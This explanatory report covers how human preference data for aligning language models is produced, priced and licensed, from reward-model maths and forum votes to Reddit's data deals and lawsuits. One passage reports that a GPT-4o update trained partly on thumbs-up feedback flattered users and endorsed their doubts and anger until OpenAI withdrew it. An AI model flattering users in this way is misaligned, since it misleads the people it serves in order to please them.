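# How commercial markets for human-written text change the supply and quality of alignment data

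## What alignment data is and where its human part comes from

Alignment data is the body of judgements and examples that developers use to train an AI model to behave as they intend. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text. It picks up languages, facts and programming that way, but it doesn't learn to be helpful. Given a question, a pretrained model may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. After pretraining, developers use alignment data to teach the model which responses people want.

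People supply a good part of this data, and much of what they supply is now bought and sold. Discussion sites sell access to their archives, and specialist companies pay workers to compare chatbot answers. These payments affect how much alignment data exists, whose views it reflects and how easily someone can manipulate it.

Pretraining text is far more plentiful than alignment data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for its model Claude Opus 5. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) counts about 86,000 pairs of responses in the public set of human comparisons that Anthropic collected for an early assistant. The same text can serve both purposes. An answer on the programming site Stack Overflow is pretraining text when a model learns to predict its words,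 and becomes alignment data when a developer pairs it with a lower-voted answer and trains a model to tell which is better.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the model writes two responses. Response A explains how to request an itemised list of deductions and warns that deadlines differ from place to place. Response B offers sympathy and suggests a lawyer. A person reads both and picks A. The record of that choice is a preference pair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and Z is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The record leaves out why the person preferred A and how strongly. There is usually no true label to check Z against, because two careful people may want different things.

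A developer then trains a reward model on thousands of such pairs. A reward model is typically a language model with its last layer changed, so that it outputs a single number, the reward r, instead of a next word. Since the training data holds only choices and no scores, the developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

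Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Conversely, a 60–40 split among judges implies a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Gaps also add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if nobody compared those two. A limited number of comparisons can therefore cover responses that no human has judged.

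Training adjusts the reward model to assign the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the model scores A 1 point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the judge picked A and 1.31 when the judge picked B.

The formula loses information about how strongly people hold their preferences. A 60–40 split produces the same gap of 0.41 whether everybody leans slightly towards A or 60% of people badly want A and the other 40% cannot stand it. As developers normally use it, the formula also treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of some population, and which population that is depends on who did the labelling.

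In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's scores steer the training of the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them with one or more reward signals, and an update makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant in which the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response is given a credit equal to the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get credits of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

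Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the same preference pairs, without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In the Bradley–Terry formula, DPO replaces the reward with a measure of how much more likely each response has become since training began. A developer who switches from RLHF to DPO therefore still needs just as much human work to produce preference pairs.

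People, often specialists, also contribute to alignment data by writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade responses. For a question about taking ibuprofen with blood thinners, a pharmacist might award five points for naming the bleeding risk, three for sending the reader to a doctor and two for not inventing a dose. A response that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10. Unlike a bare preference label, this gives an absolute score and the reasons for it. Once the rubric is written, it can be used to grade the next thousand responses without the pharmacist reading them.

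A comparison by Wang and colleagues hints at why written criteria matter. They looked at two popular tests in which an AI judge picks the better answer. The judge in one has instructions to favour answers that are helpful, relevant and concise; the judge in the other must simply choose the best output from a human perspective. Scores on the second test rose strongly with the length of the answer, until the researchers corrected for length. (The first judge also has to reason before its verdict, so the criteria may not deserve all the credit.)

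Some parts of training do not need human judgement. Wang and colleagues note that simple rules now check most answers in mathematics and coding, where a solution works or fails. In their view, reward models remain indispensable where nobody can write an accurate rule, and developers still depend on human preferences in those cases.

### How forum votes became preference pairs

Hiring people to supply those preferences is expensive, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives as a reason to look for a cheaper source. The team at Anthropic added a stage between pretraining and training on human comparisons. In it, they trained the reward model on public data from Reddit, Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism, and Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow.

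For Stack Exchange they scored every answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes got −1. Then they drew two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher one "better". Take a question with three answers:

- The first has 3 upvotes and the asker's acceptance, which makes 2 + 1 = 3.
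- The second has 10 upvotes. Log₂ 11 is 3.46, which rounds to 3.
- The third has a single upvote and scores 1.

The first two answers tie, so they cannot form a pair, even though one has more than three times as many votes as the other. Either can form a pair with the third. One person's acceptance counts about as much here as doubling everyone else's votes.

The method yielded 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, where the team treated the comment with more upvotes as the better one. Training on forum pairs first helped most when data for a new task was scarce. It significantly improved models above roughly a billion parameters when they had 500 pairs from the new task, but the benefit was smaller with 5,000. Forum votes could thus replace some purchased comparisons, but only some. The team also found that coarse labels, "good" and "bad",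 transferred to new tasks better than the forum's exact ranking, by about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs. They attributed this to models often having to unlearn a forum's particular order before they can learn another.

Anthropic trained all the preference models for its early assistant on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on purpose-made human feedback, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

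Researchers at Stanford later released a public dataset of the same kind, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). In one example, a cook asks how to take raspberries apart down to the seeds. One comment proposes an enzyme that dissolves the tissue, and another says that raspberry stains on a dress fade within weeks. The Stanford team counted a comment as preferred only if it was posted after the other comment and still scored higher.

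The largest published effort came in May 2025, when Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained reward models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They had first compared three forums, using 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4%, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. When they used the large model as the starting point for the reward model in Qwen's internal RLHF process, results on five in-house tests rose by 1 to 8 points. However, adding more forum data brought no clear improvement on tests of subjective preference, even though reward models matter most for subjective questions.

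Forums also hold fewer usable comparisons than their size suggests. A preference pair needs two answers to the same question with different vote counts, but Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer and many answers have no votes. Cutting the answers to a question from four to two reduces the possible pairs from six to one. If people post less, the supply of preference pairs can therefore shrink much faster than the supply of text.

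### What a vote measures besides quality

The simplest complication is that earlier comments have more time to collect votes. Suppose an early comment reaches 1,000 readers and earns 50 votes, while a better one arrives late, reaches 200 readers and earns 20. Readers voted for the later comment twice as often, but a rule that counts only votes labels the early one better. Askell and colleagues describe no correction for this in their Reddit data. The Stanford rule discards the pair, but it also discards every case in which the early comment was better.

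Position on the page matters too. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found that Reddit users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. That finding concerns front-page posts, but *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) modelled the same effect for answers on Stack Exchange. In its model, the chance of an upvote follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. That chance depends on the answer's quality, the share of positive votes already showing, the answer's relative length, and a term β/(1 + D), where D is the answer's rank on the page. With β set to 1 for illustration, an answer that half its voters would upvote in first place would be upvoted by about 43% in fourth.

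Voters also follow one another's votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on an unnamed Reddit-like news site. Over five months, MIT News reported, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments. An artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. When the artificial vote was a downvote, other users tended to correct it.

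The pattern looked different on Reddit itself. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They gave roughly two-thirds of them a random upvote or downvote, left the rest alone for comparison, and recorded the scores four days later. One upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no reliable effect on the average for comments. One downvote cut the final score of comments by 37%. Since SHP consists of Reddit comments, this experiment is the better guide to it, and the main worry is an early downvote rather than an early upvote. The Stanford timing rule doesn't protect against this, because a stray downvote on the older comment can make the newer one win.

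Acceptance by the asker, which both Anthropic and Qwen counted in an answer's favour, may be an even weaker signal. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of 250 Stack Exchange communities over five years, found that users rely on shortcuts such as the order of answers on the page and an answer's share of the page's words, and that askers do so more than voters. Qwen's weighting is more cautious than Anthropic's because it counts acceptance as only one additional upvote.

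A reward model receives the text of an answer but not its position on the page. If position is unrelated to the text, its influence is noise that averages out in a large enough dataset. That influence can reach the trained model when position and text are correlated, for example if people who answer quickly also write in a certain way. Length is one measured case. Early in training, Qwen's reward model correctly predicted voters' preferences 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. More data narrowed the difference.

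Differences in taste do not average out so easily. Stanford's researchers warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western and English-speaking countries, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. They also found that a model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly in an unrelated one. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network. The two studies' tests differ too much to establish how well preferences carry over between subjects. Stack Exchange users may share an idea of what makes a good answer, whatever the subject, in a way that Reddit's communities do not.

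### Paid annotators, product users and machines

The Stanford team advises against using SHP to reduce harm, because well-moderated forums contain little of the toxic material a model would have to recognise. Developers pay annotators for data that forums cannot supply. The Anthropic comparisons mentioned earlier came from crowdworkers who talked with a model and chose between its responses. About 44,000 of these comparisons concern helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness, and for the latter the workers tried to draw out harmful replies. In this kind of work, annotators judge responses that a model wrote, including mistakes no forum user would make, and the developer can choose the questions. Annotators also write example answers and rubrics. Many work through data vendors such as Scale AI and Appen, which recruit them and sell the results to AI developers.

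Users of the finished product are the remaining human source. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick one of two responses shown side by side. A thumbs rating applies to a single response rather than a preference pair, but it can still serve as a reward signal. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs data to an update of GPT-4o. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem, in combination with other changes.

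AI feedback is the fourth source and the only one that is not human. A model compares or grades responses in place of a person.

### What developers disclose today

Academic work still relies on forum votes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses SHP, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) combines part of SHP with Stack Exchange votes. Much less is public about commercial models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines this duty. Compliance is patchy, as the title of the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* indicates, and the lab's researchers found some of the documents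 only by accident.

Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, dated July 2026, confirms that the training data includes preference data for reinforcement learning. The sources it lists are commercially licensed text, private datasets from other third parties, model-generated text, and chats from users who gave feedback or otherwise allowed their use. But the official template sorts data by origin, not purpose, so an outsider cannot tell which of these sources supplied the preferences, or whether forum votes are still among them. The Qwen study of 2025 remains the clearest recent evidence that a large developer has used such votes.

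### Where money enters

Forum votes reached the early reward models almost free of charge. Askell and colleagues used public downloads of Stack Exchange and Reddit, and the Stanford team collected its comments under Reddit's general terms, without any agreement with the company. Reddit and Stack Overflow have since signed licensing deals with AI developers. Money now enters each source at a different point:

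| Source | Who judges | What the developer pays for | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform text with votes | Contributors, usually unpaid | Access to the archive and to new posts | The platform |
| Paid annotators | People hired for the task | Comparisons, written answers and rubrics | Annotators, often through a data vendor that keeps a share |
| Product feedback | Users of the chatbot | Running the product and collecting the clicks | Nobody, as far as the judgement itself goes |
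| AI feedback | A model | Computing power, plus human work to write and check the instructions | Suppliers of computing or of the judging model |

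## Why human text is an unusual thing to buy and sell

A forum that sells a developer access to its archive still has the archive, and can sell the same access to a competing developer the next day. The developer often can't tell what it is getting until it has trained a model on the text. Each forum member's posts may be worth little, because someone similar has already written something close enough. Economists studied each of these unusual features before AI developers began buying text, mostly in other kinds of data.

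### Use, access and value

A good is nonrival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts rice, which disappears when someone eats it, with a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use at once. Preference data is also nonrival, so the Stanford team's pairs of Reddit comments can train any number of reward models. But the labour behind preference data is rival, because an annotator who spends an hour comparing answers for one company cannot spend that hour working for another.

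Buyers can also lose profit when competitors use the same data, even though the data is nonrival. Comparisons that make one chatbot better at tax questions give its owner an edge, which shrinks once a competitor trains on them too. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) models this effect and notes that data sellers rarely guarantee a buyer sole ownership. Heavy use can also make the data less useful. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) give the example of test questions leaking into training sets. A preference pair from a public test can't be used to test a model that has already trained on it.

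A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Preference data ranges from fully open to tightly closed. Anyone can download the Stanford pairs, while a data vendor keeps its comparisons on private servers. Forum votes lie in between, since visitors can see them but the platform can block bulk copying. Jones and Tonetti note that data is easier to lock up than ideas, because employees who change jobs take ideas with them. Once a buyer has a copy of the data, though, the seller depends largely on contracts and copyright to prevent resale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) raises this concern about data markets in general.

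The value of data also depends on who buys it, for what purpose and what they already have. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared two sets of 2,000 preference pairs, one in which both responses in every pair were good and one in which both were bad. It trained two base models on each set and measured how often the trained models won against reference answers, corrected for length. Llama 3 did slightly better after the bad pairs (2.9% against 2.7%), and Mistral did better after the good ones (4.2% against 3.3%). Owners of the two models would therefore rank the same datasets in opposite orders, although gaps this small could be chance.

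*DCRM* (2025) gives a likely reason why value varies. It measured what share of the differences between chosen and rejected responses were ones a developer would want a model to learn. The share was generally highest when the model being trained had written both responses, and lowest in ready-made pairs from other sources. If this is the reason, comparisons made for one model lose some of their value when the developer moves on to the next.

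### The buyer who cannot look first

Suppose a vendor offers 50,000 comparisons of medical answers for $500,000. The developer would like to read them before paying, but once it has the file, it can make a copy and has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox for information in 1962, and *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025) applies it to sellers of training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call it the verification paradox. They consider it worse for data than for physical goods, because inspecting data can give the buyer a perfect copy.

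A seller could compromise by offering a sample, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that a sample of data is useful even to someone who never buys the rest, unlike a test drive, which is worth nothing to someone who doesn't buy the car. For a new task, even the 500 pairs that Askell and colleagues sometimes worked with would be valuable to someone who received them for free.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes datasets as experience goods, whose quality a buyer learns only by using them, and argues that nobody can verify accuracy from the file alone. Preference data is an extreme case because it usually has no true label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes about the closest thing to an inspection. It used an independent reward model to score both responses in each pair of several preference datasets, and flagged pairs in which the "chosen" response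 might not be the better one. In some pairs from one coding dataset, both responses contained code that worked identically, and the chosen one just had more commentary. A flag doesn't prove an error, since the annotator may have had a reason that the reward model missed.

Buyers also can't tell from inspecting a text whether the seller has the right to sell it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat this legal uncertainty as a separate barrier to trade. It matters for platforms in particular, because they sell text that other people wrote.

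In other respects, buyers can check the quality of a platform's data more easily than that of a vendor's private comparisons. Anyone can read a public forum before paying for it, and a developer can train a trial model on its votes, as Wang and colleagues did with three forums. A developer that signs a licensing deal after such a test is buying permission, bulk access and future posts, and has a fair idea of their quality.

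### How bad data can drive out good

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but his numbers work for datasets too. Suppose the values of datasets to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $200,000, and each dataset is worth 50% more to a developer. If everyone could see quality, every dataset could be sold at a profit to both sides.

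The developer can't see the quality of each dataset, so it offers a single price of $100,000. Only owners who value their data at less than that accept. Their datasets are worth $50,000 on average to them and $75,000 to the developer, so the developer has overpaid. It cuts its offer to $75,000, the owners of the best remaining datasets leave, and the rest are worth $56,250 on average to the developer. At any price, the data on offer is worth only three-quarters of what the developer pays, so no trade takes place. The price attracts the sellers with the worst goods, which economists call adverse selection.

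The argument depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. Akerlof noted that trade survives if both sides have the same estimate of quality. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) argues that data sales are often closer to that situation, because the seller doesn't know what a dataset is worth to a particular buyer either. Both cases seem to apply to preference data. A vendor knows how it recruited its annotators and how thoroughly it checked their work, but not whether the pairs will improve a particular developer's model. Adverse selection can therefore drive out careful work, but not the datasets that suit a buyer best, because the sellers don't know which ones those are.

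Vendors also have less reason than car owners to refuse a low price for a good product. The owner of a good car can keep driving it, but a vendor has little use for finished comparisons except to sell them. It will probably take the low price and spend less on checking the next batch. Quality then falls because vendors produce worse data, even if none of them leaves the market.

Remedies exist, and each has a condition attached:

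- *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses documentation, certification and warranties. Documentation helps only if someone penalises false statements, and a signal of quality works only if it costs good sellers less than bad ones.
- *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction in which the buyer tests the delivered data against the quality the seller claimed. The stricter the test, the less a seller gains by exaggerating. The buyer needs a measure of quality to apply.
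- *SecDVA* (2026) uses cryptography to estimate how much a dataset would improve the buyer's model on the buyer's own test, while seller and buyer keep their data private from each other. This would address fit as well as care. For subjective preferences, however, the test set would itself have to consist of human judgements that the buyer already trusts.

Akerlof expected merchants to solve this problem by learning to recognise quality and guaranteeing it. Data vendors are the obvious candidates for that role, though he also warned that such institutions can concentrate power.

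### Why owners may share too little

Because data is nonrival, society gains when many firms use it. Jones and Tonetti ask whether firms that own data will let others use it. In their model, each firm makes a different product, say a self-driving car, and every sale generates data that improves that product and can help improve other firms' products too. A firm can earn money by selling its data and still use it, but the more competitors know about its product, the more likely one of them is to replace it. Firms therefore use all of their own data and sell little of it.

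In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, selling all its data adds 20 percentage points to a firm's yearly risk of being replaced. Firms therefore sell only 13% of their data, although selling 56% would be best for society after allowing for privacy. The loss is equivalent to giving up about 7.5% of consumption. If consumers own the data, they sell 49% and almost all of the loss disappears, because consumers don't fear competition. That result depends on consumers being unable to promise one firm exclusive access. Jones and Tonetti stress that the example illustrates the forces at work and is not an estimate for any real economy. The CGO's *Is data nonrivalrous*, a commentary on the paper, objects that the paper's conclusions depend on how it defines data and rivalry.

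The crucial premise for text is that the owner fears the buyer. When that fear is weak, firms in the model sell more, sometimes more than is ideal. A forum's owner has some reason to fear AI developers, because a chatbot can answer questions that people would otherwise bring to the forum. But refusing one developer protects the forum very little if others already have its posts, so the owner may as well take the money. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 data deals, and the only content licence they mark as exclusive is between the newspaper owner News Corp and OpenAI.

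The theory fits AI developers better than it fits forums. OpenAI's records of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could help a competitor build a better chatbot, which is the situation the theory describes. Developers don't always act on the incentive to hoard, though. Anthropic published the comparisons from its early assistant.

The model also assumes that data is a by-product of consumption and that customers don't favour firms that sell less of it. This premise fits human text less well. Forum posts are a by-product, but contributors who dislike a licensing deal can stop posting. Annotators produce comparisons only when someone pays for them, so comparisons aren't a by-product. Forcing developers to share the comparisons they buy would spread existing ones more widely, but could leave less reason to pay for new ones.

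### Why individuals may sell too cheaply

Jones and Tonetti worry about data that firms already hold. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) start with the individuals who supply the data and reach an almost opposite conclusion. One person's data helps a buyer predict similar people, including those who refused to sell. This effect on people who took no part in the sale is called a data externality.

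Take two similar people, Ana and Ben. Each loses $10 if a buyer can model them fully. If Ben sells, the buyer can already model Ana at 80%, so she has lost $8 whatever she does. Selling costs her only the last $2. In the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues, the price is the value a person places on privacy times the additional information that her own sale reveals: $10 × (100% − 80%) = $2. At that price, Ana's position looks like this:

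| | Ben sells | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sells for $2 | −$8 | −$8 |
| Ana refuses | −$8 | $0 |

If Ben sells, Ana is no worse off selling her data for $2 than keeping it, and an extra cent would make her prefer to sell. The same is true for Ben if Ana sells, so both selling at $2 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own decision. If the data is worth $14 to the buyer, the buyer pays $4 and gains $10, while Ana and Ben lose $16 between them. The trade destroys $6 of value even though everyone took part voluntarily.

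It is also an equilibrium for both to refuse, since neither would give up $10 of privacy for $2 if the other refused. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) describes a "divide and conquer" strategy that lets the buyer rule this out. The buyer pays Ana $10, which covers her loss whatever Ben does, and then offers Ben $2. The total of $12 is below $14, so the harmful trade goes ahead.

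A low price doesn't always make the trade wasteful. If the data were worth $25 to the buyer, the same trade would create $5 of value overall and still leave Ana and Ben $16 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market works efficiently if the people who care most about privacy don't resemble anyone else, but can fail badly if they resemble people who care little about privacy and sell their data. Competition between platforms doesn't fix this.

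The discount can be steep. In one of their examples, two people value privacy exactly as much as the buyer values the information. If the correlation between the two people is 0.9, the formula gives a price of 0.50 for one person's data alone but only about 0.44 for both, or 0.22 each. Bergemann and colleagues show that as the number of people grows, each person's payment shrinks towards zero and total payments stay below a fixed ceiling, while the buyer's revenue keeps growing. Their result requires the buyer to pool the data without names, as reward models normally do with everyone's choices.

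The argument applies to text for training models only if several premises hold. One is that some people's preferences can be predicted from other people's, and a reward model is useful only to the extent that they can. The similarity between people has limits, as the Stanford team found with unrelated subreddits.

There must also be a harm that spreads to people who don't sell. For public forum posts, the loss of privacy may be small, but the harm could be lost work instead. Suppose ten pharmacists write rubrics that teach a model to answer questions about medicines. An eleventh who refuses loses as much business to the model as she would have by taking part, so she might as well accept a small fee. The reasoning is the same as in Ana's case, provided that the model replaces some of the pharmacist's work.

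The externality can also be positive. If some Welsh speakers compare chatbot answers in Welsh, every Welsh speaker may get a better chatbot. Bergemann and colleagues allow for this case, in which people supply too little data because nobody pays them for the benefit to others. For preference data, a positive externality is at least as plausible as a negative one, and both can occur at once. For example, the same rubrics could help patients and hurt pharmacists.

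The theory is least accurate about the terms of sale. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the buyer makes each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Forum contributors usually get no offer, because the platform sells their posts under its terms of service. Annotators get an offer, but it has to cover their time as well as their information. Data externalities could lower the payment for information, but they can't push the price of an hour's work to zero.

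### How buyers and sellers set a price

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort data deals by how the parties arrive at a price. Both authors work for Open Data Labs, a data-market company, and so have an interest in the view that data is a valuable asset in need of better markets. They take their cases from company announcements, filings and press reports and call the resulting picture representative, which is hard to check when most deals are private. The categories themselves are useful all the same:

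| Pricing form | What the buyer pays for | Example | Use for preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song or minute of video | $5,000 per HarperCollins book | Possible, as a price per comparison |
| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole collection for a set time | News Corp and OpenAI: over $250 million in five years, partly in credits | Forum posts with votes |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Scale AI | Comparisons of responses the developer supplies |
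| Commissioning | New data made to the buyer's specification | Mercor, which charges for experts' hours plus its own fee | Rubrics, expert answers and comparisons |
| Implicit exchange | A free or subsidised product, in return for rights to users' data | Free chatbots | Thumbs ratings and choices between two responses |

Most purpose-made preference data comes through service or commissioning. Both reduce the problem of context, because the developer specifies the task and can supply responses from its own model. They don't remove the verification problem. A developer that pays by the hour knows how many hours it bought but not how carefully people worked. Implicit exchange involves no outside seller, since the developer collects the clicks itself, so other developers have nothing to buy.

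Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also report that curated data for the later stages of training sells at a premium. This would fit with buyers paying extra for sources they trust, but the higher price could equally reflect the cost of specialists' time.

### Predictions about quantity, quality and concentration

The models predict that developers will rarely sell their own preference data to one another, while platforms will license theirs to several buyers. They also predict that individuals who do receive offers will accept little more than payment for their time, and even less when many similar people are selling. None of the models shows whether people will keep writing once a platform sells their posts. If they stop, the market could shrink the supply of new text even as it spreads existing text more widely.

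If the lemons account is right, quality should suffer most where buyers can't check it, so private comparisons on subjective questions should suffer more than public forum posts or code that buyers can run. Buyers should also pay more to vendors with good reputations, and vendors should exaggerate less when developers test their work after delivery. If unknown vendors sold equally careful work at the same price, that would count against the account.

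Jones and Tonetti find that nonrival data gives firms a reason to merge, since a merged firm can use all of its data everywhere, and that a large stock of data may keep newcomers out. Buyers' reliance on trusted vendors also encourages market concentration. Non-exclusive licences counteract it, but only if smaller developers can afford them.

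## Licensing deals and closed platforms: who can still get the text

A platform can sell the same archive to every AI developer, but it doesn't have to, and it can cut off free access to its text at the same time. Reddit is the best-documented case because it is a listed company that must report its revenue, and because its lawsuits have put licensing details that are usually private into court records. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, whose text has also been used as alignment data, made different choices.

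### How Reddit began to charge

Until 2023, anyone could collect Reddit posts in bulk through the site's Data API, which gives programs the text, posting time and score of each comment. An independent archive called Pushshift used the API to copy most of the site, including 5.6 billion comments by 2019, and offered the copy to researchers for free. Such an archive is useful for alignment because it includes times and scores, both of which the Stanford team needed to build its preference pairs.

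In April 2023, Reddit announced that heavy users of its API would have to pay. Its new terms also barred them from training models on posts without the rights holders' permission. In May, Reddit cut off the Pushshift archive, which it accused of breaking its rules. It later let the archive serve only Reddit moderators. Thousands of subreddits closed temporarily in protest.

Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 requests, so requesting a million threads once each would have cost $240. That price alone would not have kept researchers out, but it did not include permission to train a model on the results. AI developers had to negotiate for that.

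In its February 2024 IPO prospectus, Reddit put the total value of its data licences at $203 million over two to three years. Google pays a reported $60 million a year for the right to train its models on Reddit's content, according to Quartz. OpenAI signed a similar deal in May 2024.

These sums are small beside Reddit's advertising business. For the third quarter of 2025, Reddit (2025) reported $36 million in "other" revenue, which includes data licensing, out of a total of $585 million. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reported that a year later the figure was $48 million, while advertising brought in $847 million. Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, so even if licensing accounted for the whole $48 million, each would have earned the company less than a fifth of a cent that quarter. That average includes a great deal of text nobody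 would buy separately, but it suggests that most contributors would get very little if Reddit shared the money with them.

### One robots.txt for Google, another for everyone else

A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated crawlers may fetch. Following it is voluntary. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) reports the history of Reddit's file as presented in court by SerpApi, a company that Reddit is suing. In that account, Reddit began serving a new version on 1 July 2024 that disallowed all crawlers from the entire site, but it served Google a different file. Three days later, a consultant used one of Google's testing tools to fetch the version that Google's crawler sees, and it still permitted crawling.

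Microsoft confirmed that its search engine, Bing, stopped crawling Reddit on the day of the change. According to SerpApi's filing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant also could no longer index new conversations. Reddit had promised to keep giving access to organisations such as the Internet Archive, the non-profit library of old web pages, but according to the same filing it cut the Archive off in August 2025.

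### The suits against Anthropic, SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's users keep the rights to their posts and grant Reddit a non-exclusive licence. In the United States, the holder of such a licence generally cannot sue others for copyright infringement, so Reddit has had to rely on other areas of law.

In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train Claude. The complaint makes five claims, including breach of Reddit's user agreement and interference with its servers. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explains that the venue matters because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence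 to copyright claims but not to contract claims. Thompson also wrote that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but she was deciding where the case should be heard, based on allegations Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

The other suit concerns an indirect route to Reddit's text, through Google's search results. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, which runs automated searches on Google and sells the results. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that the three scrapers fetched almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. They allegedly disguised their programs as ordinary people to get past Google's defences. Those defences include SearchGuard, which Internet Cases describes as a system of puzzles and hidden browser tests that separates people from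 bots.

Reddit relies here on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to bypass technical barriers around copyrighted works. On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the core of the case to proceed. He found that SearchGuard controls access to online works and that the law is meant to protect against injuries like Reddit's, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He dismissed the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment against SerpApi. He also dismissed a claim under a part of the DMCA that covers barriers to copying. According to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), he did so because SearchGuard blocks access to content but doesn't control what people do with it afterwards.

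Google has had less success with a similar suit. In July 2026 another federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that scraping public search results does not circumvent copyright protection merely because Google blocks scrapers (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). She dismissed the rest of the suit on 9 November, according to *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (Novaknown, 2026). The two judges have disagreed about the same barrier, and neither has held a trial.

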